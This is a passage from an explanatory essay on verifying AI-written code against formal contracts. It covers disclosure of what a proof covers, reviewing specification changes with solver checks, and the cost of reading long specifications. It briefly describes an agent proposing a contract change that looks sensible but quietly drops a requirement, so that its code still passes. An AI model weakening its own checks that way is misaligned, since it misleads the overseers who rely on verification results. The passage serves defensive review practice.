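- **Not proved:** Requirements 3 to 8, with the check used for each and its result.
- **Known problems:** Failed checks, checks that nobody ran, and faults that the bank has decided to accept.
- **Expiry:** Changes that would make the report out of date, such as a new database.

The second item matters because readers can easily mistake a proof about a model for a proof about the code. Category Labs first proved its fee property for a model and later proved that the C++ function for the balance checks was equivalent to that model. Anyone reporting the result between those two proofs would have had to state that it covered only the model.

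The number of rejected results gives readers some evidence about the contract itself. Similarly, Vempaty and colleagues want anyone who publishes the share of programs that a verifier accepts to also report at least one of two measures of the specification, and preferably both. The first is whether the contract refers to a separate specification, and the second is whether it accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones. Each measure misses faults that the other can detect.

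Anthropic's FlashProve is a good example of disclosure. The prototype lets a customer check that a particular language model produced a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the system exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code, and the team doesn't promise that the three agree. Someone has to read the Lean statements by hand to check. The team also discloses that the program that generates the proofs isn't formally verified.

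### Reading specification changes first

An agent's next pull request might change 400 lines of code and one line of the contract. The reviewer should read that one line first. The verifier can check whether the new code still meets an unchanged contract, but if the contract changes, a pass shows only that the code meets the new version, not that the bank wanted it. Locking the contract stops an agent from changing it alone, but someone still has to judge the changes the agent proposes.

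Suppose the agent proposes to replace n ≤ bal(a) with

n ≤ bal(a) + credit(a),

where credit(a) is an arranged overdraft. The change is short and has a sensible purpose, but it abolishes requirement 2.

A solver can help the reviewer see this. Let P and Q be the old precondition and postcondition, and P′ and Q′ the new ones. The new contract can safely replace the old one if

P ⇒ P′, and (P and Q′) ⇒ Q.

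The first condition means that the function still accepts every call it used to accept. The second means that it still guarantees everything it used to guarantee for those calls. If both hold, callers that relied on the old contract are safe, and the reviewer can read the change quickly. If one fails, the solver can give an example, such as an account with a balance of 100 and a credit limit of 50, from which a customer sends 120. The old contract for unverified callers requires a refusal, while the new one requires a payment that leaves the balance at −20. A manager who can't read the formulas can still decide whether that is acceptable.

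Cedar's tools can do this for access rules. They can check whether a new set of rules allows everything the old set did, or whether the two sets are equivalent, and if not, produce a specific request as a counterexample. Torlak tried a demonstration version on eight example applications. The median query took under 20 milliseconds to generate and under 40 to solve, and the tool found possible mistakes in three applications. But comparing two versions can't reveal a requirement that is missing from both, such as the one about retries.

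Reading the specification first works only if people can read all of it. Suppose a careful reader manages 200 lines an hour. Cedar's 2024 model, about a tenth the length of its production code, would take roughly a day to read. At the same ratio, a system with a million lines of code would have 100,000 lines of specification, which would take 500 hours. Reviewers will then skim the specification, as many now skim the code.

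A reader could easily miss a small error in a long specification. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports a wrong rounding constant in libcrux's specification of ML-KEM, an encryption method designed to withstand quantum computers. A correct program would fail verification against that specification.

One remedy is to prove short properties of the long specification. Someone can understand and approve "one applicable forbid rule denies the request" without reading Cedar's model, and Lean can check that the model has this property. The approval doesn't extend to the rest of the model, so the team should choose properties that cover the worst mistakes.

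Another is to link every part of the specification to the sentence it came from, so that a reviewer can check a small piece at a time. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes an AI system that does this for Cedar rules. Before writing any rules, the system works out the formal target from material that has already been reviewed, and it keeps that target fixed while it repairs the rules. On 200 cases with known correct rules, its results were equivalent to the correct ones 89.0% of the time, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the rules directly.

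June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn in Inc. Russia's article that automating specifications with AI can give developers a false sense of security. If nobody at the bank has read a clause of the specification or approved a short property that covers it, the bank should list that clause among its assumptions and name someone to accept the risk.
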